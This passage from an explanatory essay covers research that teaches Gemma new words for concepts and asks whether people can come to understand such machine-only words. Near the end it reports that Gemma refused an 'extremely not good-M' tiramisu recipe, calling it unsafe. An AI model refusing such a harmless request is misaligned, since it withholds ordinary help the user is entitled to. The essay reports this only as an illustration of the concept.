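Hewitt and colleagues made such words for Gemma, a language model from Google. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for a new word, put the word into requests, and trained only that embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

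Two of the researchers' new words stood for human ideas. One helped Gemma follow instructions about length. Without it, none of Gemma's answers met the researchers' requests for long answers, but with it many did. The other word made answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The new word greatly raised this chance.

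The third word, which we can call good-M, meant an answer that Gemma itself would rate as good. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them, and the researchers used the ones it rated highest and lowest for training. After training, requests for "extremely good-M" answers produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" answers.

Only this third experiment concerns a machine concept that people might learn, and it provides little evidence about people. The researchers read an answer and noticed that it was effusive and used rich language. The first two experiments show that a model can learn a word for a human idea. This is useful for controlling the model but doesn't test whether anyone understands it.

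Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Larger models may come to share our concepts anyway. They reply that machines with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack, as AlphaZero seems to.
- A complete map of a network's parts might make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.
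- Existing words may be enough if we allow long descriptions. They concede that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one.

That last concession weakens the claim in the paper's title. If a long description would be enough for understanding, new words make that understanding easier to share and use, but they aren't necessary for it.

### A synonym that only machines share

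A model that has been taught a new word can sometimes describe what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery or wrong answers, and then asked it what the words meant. They tested each description by replacing the new word in a request with it. If the new word meant "flattering", asking for a flattering answer should have the same effect as using the new word.

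On average, the new words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behavior to that of the training examples. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's statements, moved it 83% of the way. Gemma's most common single-word synonyms moved it 25% of the way.

Gemma gave a very strange synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

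The description "lack" shows the risk of using models to test descriptions meant for people. It passes the test, even with a second model as the reader, but most people asked for a "lack" answer would have no idea what to write. A description can also pass while giving people the wrong idea. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, more than matching the effect of the training examples. Its instructions included replying with a random word or string of characters. A person who followed them might write gibberish and learn little about what a wrong answer is.

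Model readers are still useful. The results from *C²R* and the medical experts suggest that people and models will probably read a description in much the same way when it uses ordinary words for an ordinary topic. A model reader is also good for finding descriptions that fail. If it can't predict a feature from "words related to technology", there's a fair chance that a person couldn't either. But a model reader's success is weakest as evidence about people when the concept is unfamiliar, which is when a new description would be most valuable.

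### Using a new word correctly

Suppose Jia types the word good-M in her requests whenever she wants an answer that Gemma would rate highly, and she gets one. She is using the word correctly, but Gemma is doing all the interpreting, and she could get the same answers by pressing a button.

We could instead show Jia pairs of new answers and ask which one is more good-M. On the performance view, she understands the word if she nearly always agrees with Gemma's ratings. On the reasons view, she also has to say what makes an answer good-M, and "because it's good-M" only repeats the label. The word "malignant" linked Clara's answers to what she already knew about cancer, but Jia starts with no such connections for "good-M" and has to build them.

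The word can be combined with others, so it can also be used to test the dependence view. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good-M", it refused, replying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. If Jia thinks good-M means effusive and richly worded, she would have expected a dull recipe. Someone who knew that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings could have predicted the refusal.

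Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. A new word lets people ask questions about the concept, and Jia can now ask why a refusal is the opposite of good-M. If she eventually explains the word as "a full, enthusiastic answer that doesn't refuse", she will have an explicit rule in existing words that another person can try to use to rank Gemma's answers.
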